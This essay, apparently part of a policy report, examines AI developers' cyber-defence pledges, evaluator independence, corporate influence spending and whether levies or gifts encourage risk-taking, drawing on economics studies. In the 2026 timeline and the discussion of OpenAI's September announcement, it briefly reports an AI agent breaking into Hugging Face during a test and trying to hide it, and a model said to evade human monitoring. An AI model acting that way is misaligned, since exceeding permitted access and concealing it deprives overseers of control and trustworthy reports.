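A study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good experimental evidence for pooling. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particles when the true figure was 59 percent. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the system for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them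 a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment made these changes together, so pooling alone may have had a smaller effect. Measuring smoke twice is also easier than repeating a test of a model that the developer has since changed. Even so, a government could copy most of the design by assigning each developer an evaluator, instead of letting the developer choose one, and paying a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

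Paying several years in advance is the next best protection, and a developer can do it without waiting for a law. The protection weakens as the renewal date approaches, so the evaluator should know at least a year or two beforehand whether it will get more money. Long grants would also help evaluators hire researchers, since they have to compete with developers' salaries.

Appointments matter because someone still has to decide which questions to study. A scientific academy could nominate the members of a research committee for fixed terms, and the law could exclude anyone who owned shares in a developer or had recently worked for one. Excluding recent employees would rule out many of the people who best understand frontier models. One compromise, modelled on the Health Effects Institute's second committee, would let people with recent industry experience advise on how to run the tests, while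 a separate group with no such ties reviewed the results.

Publication rights protect existing findings, but they don't help with questions that nobody has studied. Some redactions will always be necessary, because no responsible evaluator would publish working instructions for an attack, but an independent referee could decide on them instead of the developer. Redactions that protect a commercial lead could expire after a year, since rivals usually catch up within months. Instructions that would help attackers could stay secret for longer.

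Disclosure is the weakest of these safeguards. Most drug trials already declare their sponsors, and sponsored trials still favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. A reader who knows that Anthropic pays Accenture can be more cautious about Accenture's reports, but can't tell what a different evaluator would have found. Disclosure is still worth having because it takes little effort and allowed Cochrane to measure the bias in drug trials.

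None of these safeguards guarantees evaluators access. Even if a levy paid METR's entire budget, Anthropic could still refuse to let it in. A legislature could give accredited evaluators a legal right to enter, as bank examiners have. It could also let them take unanswered warnings to the company's board and a regulator, as INPO did at Peach Bottom. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

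## Whether contributions buy legitimacy

A developer that pays for hospitals' defences may hope for lighter regulation, a smaller penalty after an accident or a better reputation. A company that makes people safer deserves some credit, so critics need to show that it gets more credit than it earned. A contribution buys legitimacy when it changes what regulators, courts or the public permit by more than it changes the risk. In money,

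legitimacy bought = extra expected loss permitted − expected loss prevented

Suppose a regulator plans to require safeguards that would cut the expected losses from a model by $200 million a year. The developer then pays for security work at hospitals that cuts those losses by $50 million a year, and the regulator drops its plan. The developer has bought permission to impose $150 million a year in expected losses that the safeguards would have prevented. If the regulator had relaxed its requirements only enough to add back $50 million a year in expected losses, the public would be no worse off.

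This definition leaves out motive, since a developer can deserve all the approval it gets for a cynical gift, and a regulator can permit too much in response to a sincere one.

### Gifts to the right places

Companies do use charity to seek political influence. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, studied 324 foundations linked to large American companies between 1998 and 2014. For each company and each member of the House of Representatives, they counted the issues the company lobbied on that the member's committees also handled. When that number rose, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the member's district. When a member left Congress, gifts to the district fell for a while, because the replacement had less influence. They compared the same company and district over time, so a company's long-standing ties to a factory town can't explain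 the pattern.

The companies' political action committees (PACs), which give to candidates' campaigns, reacted much more strongly. When the overlap in issues rose by 1 percent, PAC contributions rose by about 0.637 percent and charitable gifts by 0.040 percent. If all PAC money is political, and committee seats make both kinds of giving more useful to the same degree, then

political share of charity = 0.040 ÷ 0.637 = 6.3%

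For all American corporate giving in 2014, that share would be about $1.13 billion, or two and a half times what PACs gave candidates in a year. The share doubles if a committee seat adds twice as much to the value of PAC money as to the value of charity. Even then, companies would have other motives for most of their giving. Bertrand and colleagues could not measure what the companies got in return, so their study shows that companies tried to buy influence but not whether they succeeded.

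American agencies usually have to publish proposed rules, invite comments and consider them. A second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), matched the comments that companies and non-profits made between 2003 and 2016 with records of corporate grants. In the year after a gift, a non-profit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor, and its comments resembled the donor's more closely than at other times. When a company's recent grantee had also commented on a rule, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

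The least flattering explanation is that companies buy comments from non-profits. They might instead fund non-profits that already agree with them, so that those groups can speak up. This is less corrupt, but it can still mislead an agency that doesn't know about the grant and thinks the non-profit is independent. The study measured the agency's wording and attention, which don't show whether the rule itself was weakened.

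AI developers now support open-source foundations and security groups that officials may well consult about AI rules. As an inexpensive precaution, officials could require anyone who comments on such a rule to disclose any cash or credits they have received from developers in the past two years.

### Doing enough to avoid a law

A company can also try to make a law seem unnecessary. Between 1987 and 1992, American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent although the government did not regulate them. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) found lower releases in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, after allowing for the possibility that pollution led people to join. They concluded that companies cut pollution partly to discourage campaigns for stricter rules. Companies also had to start publishing their releases in 1987,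 so some may have cut them to avoid embarrassment.

In their model, the public can gain when companies prevent a law by volunteering protection. Suppose campaigners could win a law that gives hospitals $100 million of protection a year, but campaigning costs $30 million a year, so the public would gain $70 million a year. If developers volunteer $75 million of protection a year, the public does better by accepting it, and the developers spend less than the law would have cost them.

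The model assumes that companies can't withdraw what they have volunteered. That is reasonable for a cleaner production line, but a developer can let free credits expire. If the developers in the example cut their help to $20 million once the campaign had ended, the public would be $50 million a year worse off than with the law. A multi-year contract would remove much of this risk.

A company that supports regulation may have strategic reasons too. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the aluminium company Alcoa backed compulsory climate legislation while asking lawmakers to take account of its earlier voluntary emissions cuts. An AI developer could support a levy that let it deduct past gifts. OpenAI would owe about $1.2 billion a year under a 3 percent charge, based on its third-quarter revenue. If it could deduct its $1 billion Daybreak commitment at list price,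 it would avoid most of one year's bill, even if the credits had cost it far less to provide.

### Reputation as insurance

Good works may also protect a company after something goes wrong. BP ran its "Beyond Petroleum" advertising campaign from 2000 to 2008, and surveys rated BP the greenest of the big oil companies. The Deepwater Horizon spill followed in 2010. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) compared BP petrol stations with others before and after the spill. In the first month after it, BP's prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, and its sales to a sample of business customers fell by 4.2 percent.

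BP's prices fell less in cities where it had advertised more. BP might have chosen to advertise where customers were already loyal, but the result held when the researchers used election calendars to check for this. Political advertisements crowd out other kinds, so cities with more elections saw less of BP's campaign for reasons unrelated to BP. Advertising protected BP most where people cared most about the environment, even though investigators traced the disaster to mistakes by BP and its contractors.

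Donations seem to have a similar effect to advertising. Luo, Kaul and Seo (2018), in *Winning us with trifles*, found that gifts by American oil companies gave them "insurance-like benefits". Flammer (2013) found that when companies harmed the environment, share prices fell less for those with stronger environmental records. Investors may have been right to react less if a good record meant that another accident was unlikely.

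Evidence from law enforcement fits the definition of buying legitimacy better, because researchers can compare the penalty with the offence. Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019), in *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, examined 131 American foreign-bribery cases from 1989 to 2016, nearly all of which ended in a negotiated settlement. For bribes that had brought in the same revenue, a company with a social responsibility score one point higher paid about 30 percent, or $6.6 million, less.

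Companies with better scores might have paid bribes that were less outrageous, so the researchers used the length of each state's legal code. Companies based in states with more laws tend to score higher, and state law should not affect how a foreign subsidiary behaves. This raised the estimate to 65 percent per point, which seems too large for a scale built from about sixty indicators, although the researchers attribute the increase to imprecise scores. Charity is only one of the indicators, so the study can't isolate the effect of giving. Still, an earlier version, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), found that better-rated companies paid less without having cooperated more. Prosecutors therefore seem to give well-regarded companies some benefit of the doubt.

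### Pledges and politics in 2026

AI developers made their largest pledges in a year when they also had unusually strong reasons to want public approval.

| 2026 | Pledges | Pressure on the industry | Lobbying and elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | OpenAI Foundation plans $1 billion of grants in a year | Large technology companies lose major lawsuits | Eleven technology and AI companies and their trade groups spend $20 million on lobbying |
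| April to June | Anthropic starts Glasswing | Sanders proposes taking half of large AI companies' shares | OpenAI and Anthropic spend a record $3.17 million on lobbying |
| July to September | Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund; OpenAI's $1 billion for Daybreak | An OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face; Casar proposes an AI tax | Meta spends $5.9 million on lobbying |
| October to November | Anthropic offers free scans and sends engineers to infrastructure operators | Outside testers report weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | AI-funded groups spend on the midterm elections |

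The lobbying figures for the first three quarters come from Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026), Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). They cover different companies, so they don't form a trend. However, digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of the year OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports another jump in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties.

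The September 3 announcement has the most suspicious timing. OpenAI committed $1 billion to Daybreak on the same day it unveiled Astra, a model it said could sometimes try to evade human monitoring. Less than two months earlier, one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

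However, a company that sincerely wanted to help would have good reason to choose the same day, because defenders need more help when a stronger model appears. Glasswing also launched when it did because Anthropic had a new model. The OpenAI Foundation's sudden generosity has an ordinary explanation too, since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the foundation a very valuable stake in the company. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that the foundation's predecessor gave away only $7.6 million in 2024.

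Coincidences are also likely in a busy year. If a damaging incident, lawsuit or bill arrived at random about once a month, a pledge made on a random date would have a 63 percent chance of coming within 30 days after one. The date a developer approved the money, if its internal records were available, could be better evidence than the date of the pledge. A budget approved before the July breach could not have been a response to it, whereas one that managers drew up in a week in August would look more like a response. Even proof that a company acted to repair its reputation would not show that regulators went easier on it.

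### Spending on elections

The industry's election money has a clearer purpose. One aim was to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to sympathetic political groups before the midterms. Some of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and some to groups that don't disclose their donors.

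The two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost in June. These figures come from an analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The analysis also found that much of Leading the Future's money came from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, which is different from the company itself paying.

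A backlash from both parties then led the networks to adopt more cautious tactics, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, so the two networks evidently want different laws.

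Spending that voters can see may therefore lower their approval of the industry. Bertrand and colleagues warned in 2020 that limits on visible political spending could push companies towards less visible channels such as charity, and a voter backlash could do the same. If 6.3 percent of OpenAI's $1 billion commitment were political, that would be $63 million, or 28 times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Nobody knows the real share for AI developers, and the credits cost OpenAI less than their list price, but even a small political share of such large pledges could exceed a lobbying budget.

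### The case for accepting the money

Working backups make a hospital safer whatever the donor's motive. If the developer in the opening example had paid for the security work and the regulator had kept its plan, the public would have had both protections, worth up to $250 million a year. Supporters of voluntary programmes can reasonably argue that regulators should accept the help and refuse to weaken rules in return.

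A company that wants approval also has a reason to make its programme work, since failure would embarrass it. This incentive is strongest when outsiders can check the results. VulnCheck could criticise Glasswing because Anthropic publishes a register of the flaws it finds. BP's advertisements protected the company even though its customers could not inspect its wells.

A levy would probably earn a company less goodwill than a gift, because every developer has to pay it and so paying is no evidence of a company's character. In the ratings that Hong and colleagues used, companies get credit for regularly donating more than 1.5 percent of pre-tax earnings to charity, but presumably not for paying their taxes. A company paying a levy also can't choose recipients in an influential legislator's district.

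### When the state needs the revenue

But a levy could protect the industry for longer, by giving the government a reason to keep it profitable. After the tobacco settlements of 1998, cigarette companies owed American states money every year. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris in 2003 to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, dozens of states asked for a smaller bond, since the company's bankruptcy would have threatened their payments.

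An AI levy could create similar supporters. Suppose a percentage charge on revenue raises $1 billion a year for a defence programme, and a regulator considers a six-month halt that would cut developers' revenue by a quarter for those six months. The programme would lose $125 million. Hospitals that had hired engineers with the money might oppose the halt, even though it would protect them too. The state would have far more to lose under Sanders's proposal, which relies on AI companies' shares for $350 billion of public payments a year.

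A legislature can reduce this dependence by keeping the regulator's budget separate from the levy and holding a year's spending in reserve. It could also fix the levy's total, so that a fall in sales would not reduce the programme's income as long as the developers could still pay. Voluntary help also creates dependence, since a water utility that relies on free access to Daybreak has a reason not to criticise OpenAI.

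### How to tell the difference

Cash that recipients can spend with any supplier is better evidence of public spirit than credits for the donor's own product. Anthropic's programmes look weak by this test because it promised almost all of its help as credits. However, defenders could not have bought early access to its model with cash.

A developer's position on binding rules is more revealing than its contributions, especially when a rule would cost it money. Amodei's suggestion of a 3 percent tax on AI revenue counts in Anthropic's favour. It would count for more if the company's lobbyists supported a specific bill without asking for a deduction for past gifts. A developer that funded hospitals' defences while its executives paid to defeat the sponsors of safety laws would be hard to defend, even if the company and the executives each spent their own money.

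Researchers could also use Bertrand and colleagues' methods to check whether free access goes disproportionately to utilities in the districts of legislators who oversee AI, and whether non-profits' comments move closer to a developer's after a grant. Anthropic has not named the 150 organisations it admitted to Glasswing in June, so an auditor would have to do the first check in confidence. Another test would be whether developers renew grants to critics after a damaging report. Evaluators like METR refuse such money, so a developer could instead pay into a pool it doesn't control.

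The hardest test for a company to fake is whether it keeps helping after attention fades. OpenAI wants defenders to use its $1 billion by March 2027. If it keeps supporting the same water utilities for several years after that, when its share sale is complete and no AI bill is close to passing, it will be much less convincing to say that it is helping to avoid regulation.

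## Whether paying makes developers take more risk

A payment can also change how careful a developer is, even if regulators and voters keep the same standards. The developer may start to see the payment as the price of taking a risk it used to think was wrong. Its managers may feel that a generous gift entitles them to be less careful, which psychologists call moral licensing. If the payment also buys insurance or legal protection, the developer bears less of any loss and has less reason to prevent it, which is called moral hazard. The developer may also decide, perhaps correctly, that it can safely release a model sooner because hospitals are better defended.

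### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence that charging people can backfire is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., and when they were late, a teacher had to stay behind. After the study had counted late arrivals for four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70 at the time) for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. The other four charged nothing. In week 17 the six centres dropped the fine.

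| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. The contract had never specified what would happen to parents who were often late, so they had reason to fear something serious. When the fine was introduced, they learned that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen.

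They later repeated the study with records for each family (*The Second Day-Care Center Study*, 2005). Lateness rose again when the fine began and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. If developers behaved like these parents, a small levy would increase risk-taking most at the least careful companies.

*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found the opposite in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris. In January 2013 the town began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres, and late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town explained that lateness caused trouble for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study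 compares one year with the next in a single town, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the Haifa situation to people recruited online. Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and to return to their old habits once it ended. The researchers also found no sign of the shift in moral attitudes that the popular explanation requires. But they caution that survey answers may differ from behaviour in a field experiment, since people may predict their own lateness badly.

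An AI levy would most resemble the Haifa fine if it were small, fixed and the only legal consequence. A legislature could avoid this by stating that payment does not affect liability and by letting a regulator halt a release, much as the French town could exclude a child.

Companies routinely compare costs, so a levy would probably displace less guilt in them. Still, some developers hold back for reasons other than cost, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If a law had let any developer release such a model for a fee of $100 million, the managers who wanted to wait might have found it harder to persuade their colleagues.

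It isn't always bad for a fine to become a price, since a Pigouvian tax is meant to work as a price. At the time of the first Haifa study, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the 10-shekel fine was a cheap way to buy extra care. A developer that pays the full cost of the risk it creates and still goes ahead may be making the right decision. The danger is a levy that is set below the cost of the harm and leads everyone to treat the matter as settled.

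### Feeling entitled to a lapse

In the experiment that started research on moral licensing, people who had just rejected openly prejudiced statements were more likely to make a discriminatory choice in an imaginary hiring task. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) combined the available studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. This means the average person who had just done something good behaved worse than about 62 percent of the comparison group.

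That estimate now looks too high. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that weak results were less likely to be published. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that when many laboratories jointly repeated the hiring experiment, they found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

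Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, tested 25 findings by drawing studies at random from the literature and repeating them online with two and a half times as many participants as the originals.

| Effect of doing something good first | Original studies | Repeated studies |
|---|---|---|
| People then behaved worse | 73% | 8% |
| People then behaved better | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

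Moral licensing seems to depend on having an audience. If it all happened in private, these results would come close to refuting the theory. Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which someone was watching with those in which nobody was. After they corrected for unpublished studies, the effect was about half a standard deviation when participants had an audience and zero when they didn't. This would explain why online repeats mostly failed. It also suggests that people use up moral credit with their audience more than with their own conscience.

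Across 217 results, Ferguson and colleagues found reliable moral licensing only where researchers measured a bad act afterwards, such as cheating, with an effect size of 0.25. They also found that people who agreed to a small charitable request became more likely to agree to a larger one. So a developer that makes a grant to open-source maintainers might be easier to persuade to make a second, but also become a little less careful about its next release.

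Frontier developers have a large audience, so moral licensing is most plausible after a gift they announce publicly. A compulsory levy gives managers much less to feel proud of. But most of these experiments involve one person making two small choices in quick succession. Releasing a frontier model involves many people and a lot of testing, with billions of dollars at stake, and whoever approved the gift may have no say in the release.

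### When companies do both good and harm

Research on companies is more relevant but harder to interpret. In *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, Kotchen and Moon (2011) used yearly ratings of 2,914 American companies from 1991 to 2005. The ratings count good works, such as generous giving, separately from misconduct, such as breaking pollution rules. When a company's misconduct rose by one standard deviation, its good works rose by about 0.10 standard deviations the next year.

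The harm came before the good works, which is the wrong order for licensing and looks more like an attempt to repair a reputation, though people sometimes treat this as evidence of licensing. The researchers called the relationship causal in 2011 but dropped that word from the abstract when they published the paper in 2012.

Their most worrying result is that companies criticised for governance problems like excessive executive pay did not improve their governance, but did more good in other areas, such as community work and the environment. A developer criticised for weak safeguards might similarly find it easier to fund a water utility's security than to fix the safeguards.

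Ormiston and Wong (2013) looked for licensing in 49 of the largest American companies by comparing their earlier responsible conduct with their later irresponsible conduct. Companies that had behaved more responsibly were more likely to behave irresponsibly later. Nealon, who summarised the study for the University of California, adds that the tendency was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image. With only 49 companies, the result could easily have another explanation. For example, a company that advertises its virtue may attract journalists, who then find more misconduct.

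Perkins, Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*. Companies that exceeded their own targets for social performance then did less good or more harm, while those that fell short did the reverse. In separate experiments, managers' view of their company affected how moral they felt, which affected their choices.

Licensing can also affect ordinary staff. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* describes a field experiment in which researchers hired more than 1,500 workers. When they introduced a social responsibility programme, 24 percent more workers shirked their main duties. A frontier developer relies on engineers to test models thoroughly when nobody is checking, so even a much smaller effect could matter.

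### One developer under three levies

Moral hazard follows from who pays for the damage, so explaining it requires no assumptions about developers' psychology. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $40 billion disaster and could pay only $10 billion of the damages. It can keep its basic safeguards at no extra cost, spend $30 million to reduce the chance to 0.6 percent, or spend $70 million to reduce it to 0.3 percent.

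The table shows the sum of the cost of the safeguards, the expected damages the developer would pay, and the levy. The flat levy is $50 million, and the risk-priced levy is $10 million for each tenth of a percentage point of risk. In the last column, the developer pays the flat levy, and in return the law halves the developer's liability.

| Developer's yearly cost, $ million | No levy | Flat levy | Risk-priced levy | Flat levy with protection |
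|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safeguards, 1% risk | 100 | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| Better safeguards, 0.6% risk | 90 | 140 | 150 | 110 |
| Best safeguards, 0.3% risk | 100 | 150 | 130 | 135 |
| Cheapest choice | Better | Better | Best | Basic |

A flat levy adds $50 million to every row, so the developer makes the same choice as before. The risk-priced levy adds $100 million to the first row but only $30 million to the third, which makes the best safeguards worth buying. They are also the best choice for society, because the expected harm falls from $400 million to $120 million. Legal protection has the opposite effect because a disaster then costs the developer less, so the developer drops the better safeguards it would have bought even without a levy.

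The model assumes that the developer can comfortably afford the levy. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses a theory in which a company close to failing for ordinary business reasons spends less on safety, because spending more brings failure closer. It also cites studies in which companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. A flat levy could therefore make a struggling developer less careful. But even at OpenAI, a 3 percent charge on revenue would have added less than 3 percent to the third-quarter loss, so the levy alone would probably not have made it much less careful.

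### Evidence from banks, reactors and insurers

American banks once paid flat rates for deposit insurance, so a bank that made riskier loans kept all the extra profit. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that formal deposit insurance tended to make banking systems less stable, especially where institutions were weak. Armen Hovakimian, Edward Kane and Luc Laeven later studied 56 countries and found that insurance encouraged risk-taking less where it had features such as risk-based premiums or limits on cover. Countries with those features may also supervise banks better, so pricing may not explain all of the difference.

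The evidence on nuclear power is less clear. Economists disagree about how much the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability was worth to reactor owners. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules then in force. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million.

A subsidy of either size would make nuclear power cheaper, but it wouldn't necessarily make operators careless. An operator that causes a meltdown can still lose its plant and its licence, and the cap doesn't protect it from either loss. As Trout complains, the government's fees for its part of the cover did not reward safety, so any reward had to come from elsewhere, such as private insurers. Congress later phased out the government's cover in favour of the industry pool because it worried that operators would rely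 on the state.

Trout argues more broadly that insurance makes a company more careful only if two conditions hold. First, the company must already be too careless, because insurance can't improve on a solvent, well-informed company that expects to pay for all the harm it does. Second, the insurer must encourage care more than the cover discourages it.

The first condition seems to hold for frontier AI, because of the judgment-proof problem and the incentive to leave safety research to rivals. Governments might also rescue a company that is too important to fail. Trout expects insurance to help most with disasters that harm people who aren't the company's customers, such as crimes committed by a model that escapes during testing. Customers already punish a company whose product harms them, but outsiders have no such power.

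The second condition is harder to meet. An insurer can inspect a developer, base its premium on its own risk, make it pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover it. But insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or helped clients avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. The federal terrorism insurance programme charges insurers essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that the programme has produced more moral hazard among insurers than similar programmes in other rich countries.

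A pool shared by rival developers also encourages them to take more risk if it pays out too readily. Friedman replies that the judgment-proof problem, where a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, is already a form of moral hazard, and that shared liability would move its cost from the public to the industry. Friedman also suggests cutting off government grants and legal protections for any company whose accident triggers the pool. That would give a developer something to lose even after its own money ran out.

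### Protection in exchange for a certificate

Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse would test these arguments. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that applied and met a higher standard of care. The certificate would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Ball does not ask developers to pay for defence, but a legislature could easily make a levy another condition of protection.

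The effect depends on what the certificate requires. Suppose the certificate is free and halves the liability of the developer in the table. If it requires the best safeguards, the developer would spend $70 million on them and expect to pay $15 million in damages. This total of $85 million is less than the $90 million it would face without a certificate, so the developer applies and becomes safer. If the certificate requires only basic safeguards, the total falls to $50 million, so the developer applies and drops its better safeguards, which raises the risk from 0.6 to 1 percent.

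Ball wants several certifying bodies to compete on matters including cost and technical standards, with measures to prevent a race to the bottom. Those measures would have to be strong, because a certifier that required $70 million of safeguards could lose business to one that required none. Similarly, auditors in Gujarat passed factories that chose and paid them.

The trade is also limited because a developer will spend no more on a certificate than the protection is worth. If victims of misuse could rarely win in court anyway, developers would accept only slightly higher standards in exchange for protection. The more often victims could win, the more demanding the standards developers would accept, but the more the public would give up by granting protection. Developers would remain liable for accidents that did not involve a customer's misuse, so they would still have an incentive to prevent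 those.

### Releasing sooner because defences are better

A developer can also have a good reason to take more risk. Suppose it will release a model only once the expected harm to outsiders has fallen to $200 million. The expected harm starts at $500 million and falls by $50 million a month as hospitals patch their systems, so the developer waits six months. If it pays for a defence programme that immediately cuts the starting figure to $350 million, it waits only three months.

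On the day of release, the expected harm is $200 million in both cases. The programme has worked, but the public has received all of the benefit as earlier access to the model rather than extra safety. That may be a good outcome, especially if the model helps doctors or defenders, but it is a worse one for people who supported the programme because they expected fewer attacks.

The developer could also overestimate how much protection it has bought. If the programme cut the harm by only $50 million, the expected harm after three months would be $300 million, and the developer would have released the model too early. This mistake would be easy to make. Under Glasswing, open-source maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, so a developer that counted reports or credits as protection would greatly overestimate the reduction in harm.

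The public evidence that developers reason this way is circumstantial. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview while keeping it from the public. This links defence to the timing of release, but it also meant that Anthropic waited. OpenAI expanded Daybreak on the day it unveiled Astra. Outsiders don't know when either company would have released its model without the programme. Developers could settle the question by publishing how much weight their release decisions give to outside defences. They could also promise to count a defence only after someone has measured the repairs.

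### What would show licensing at work

Each explanation predicts something different about when a developer becomes less careful.

| Explanation | What researchers would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The levy has become a price | Care falls when the levy starts and does not recover if the levy ends |
| Moral licensing | Care falls after publicised gifts, even in areas unrelated to the gift |
| Moral hazard | Care falls only for losses that someone else will cover, and recovers when the cover ends |
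| Better defences | Release dates move forward, and internal documents give the defences as a reason |

Researchers could measure care by how long a developer tests a finished model before release, how many people do the testing, and how often outsiders get past the safeguards. They would also need the date of each decision, because a gift that follows a safety failure fits Kotchen and Moon's pattern better than licensing. A before-and-after comparison would mislead, since developers often announce gifts alongside new models, which may be harder to make safe. Comparing similar releases by the same company, with and without a well-publicised gift beforehand, would be more informative.

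Because there are so few developers, an experiment on their staff might reveal more. Researchers could ask people who take part in release decisions at several companies to judge the same fictional safety report. Half of them would first read about their employer's donations to hospitals. If licensing is real, that half should approve the release more often. Researchers should also lead some participants in each half to expect that colleagues will see their answers, because the effect seems to depend on having an audience.
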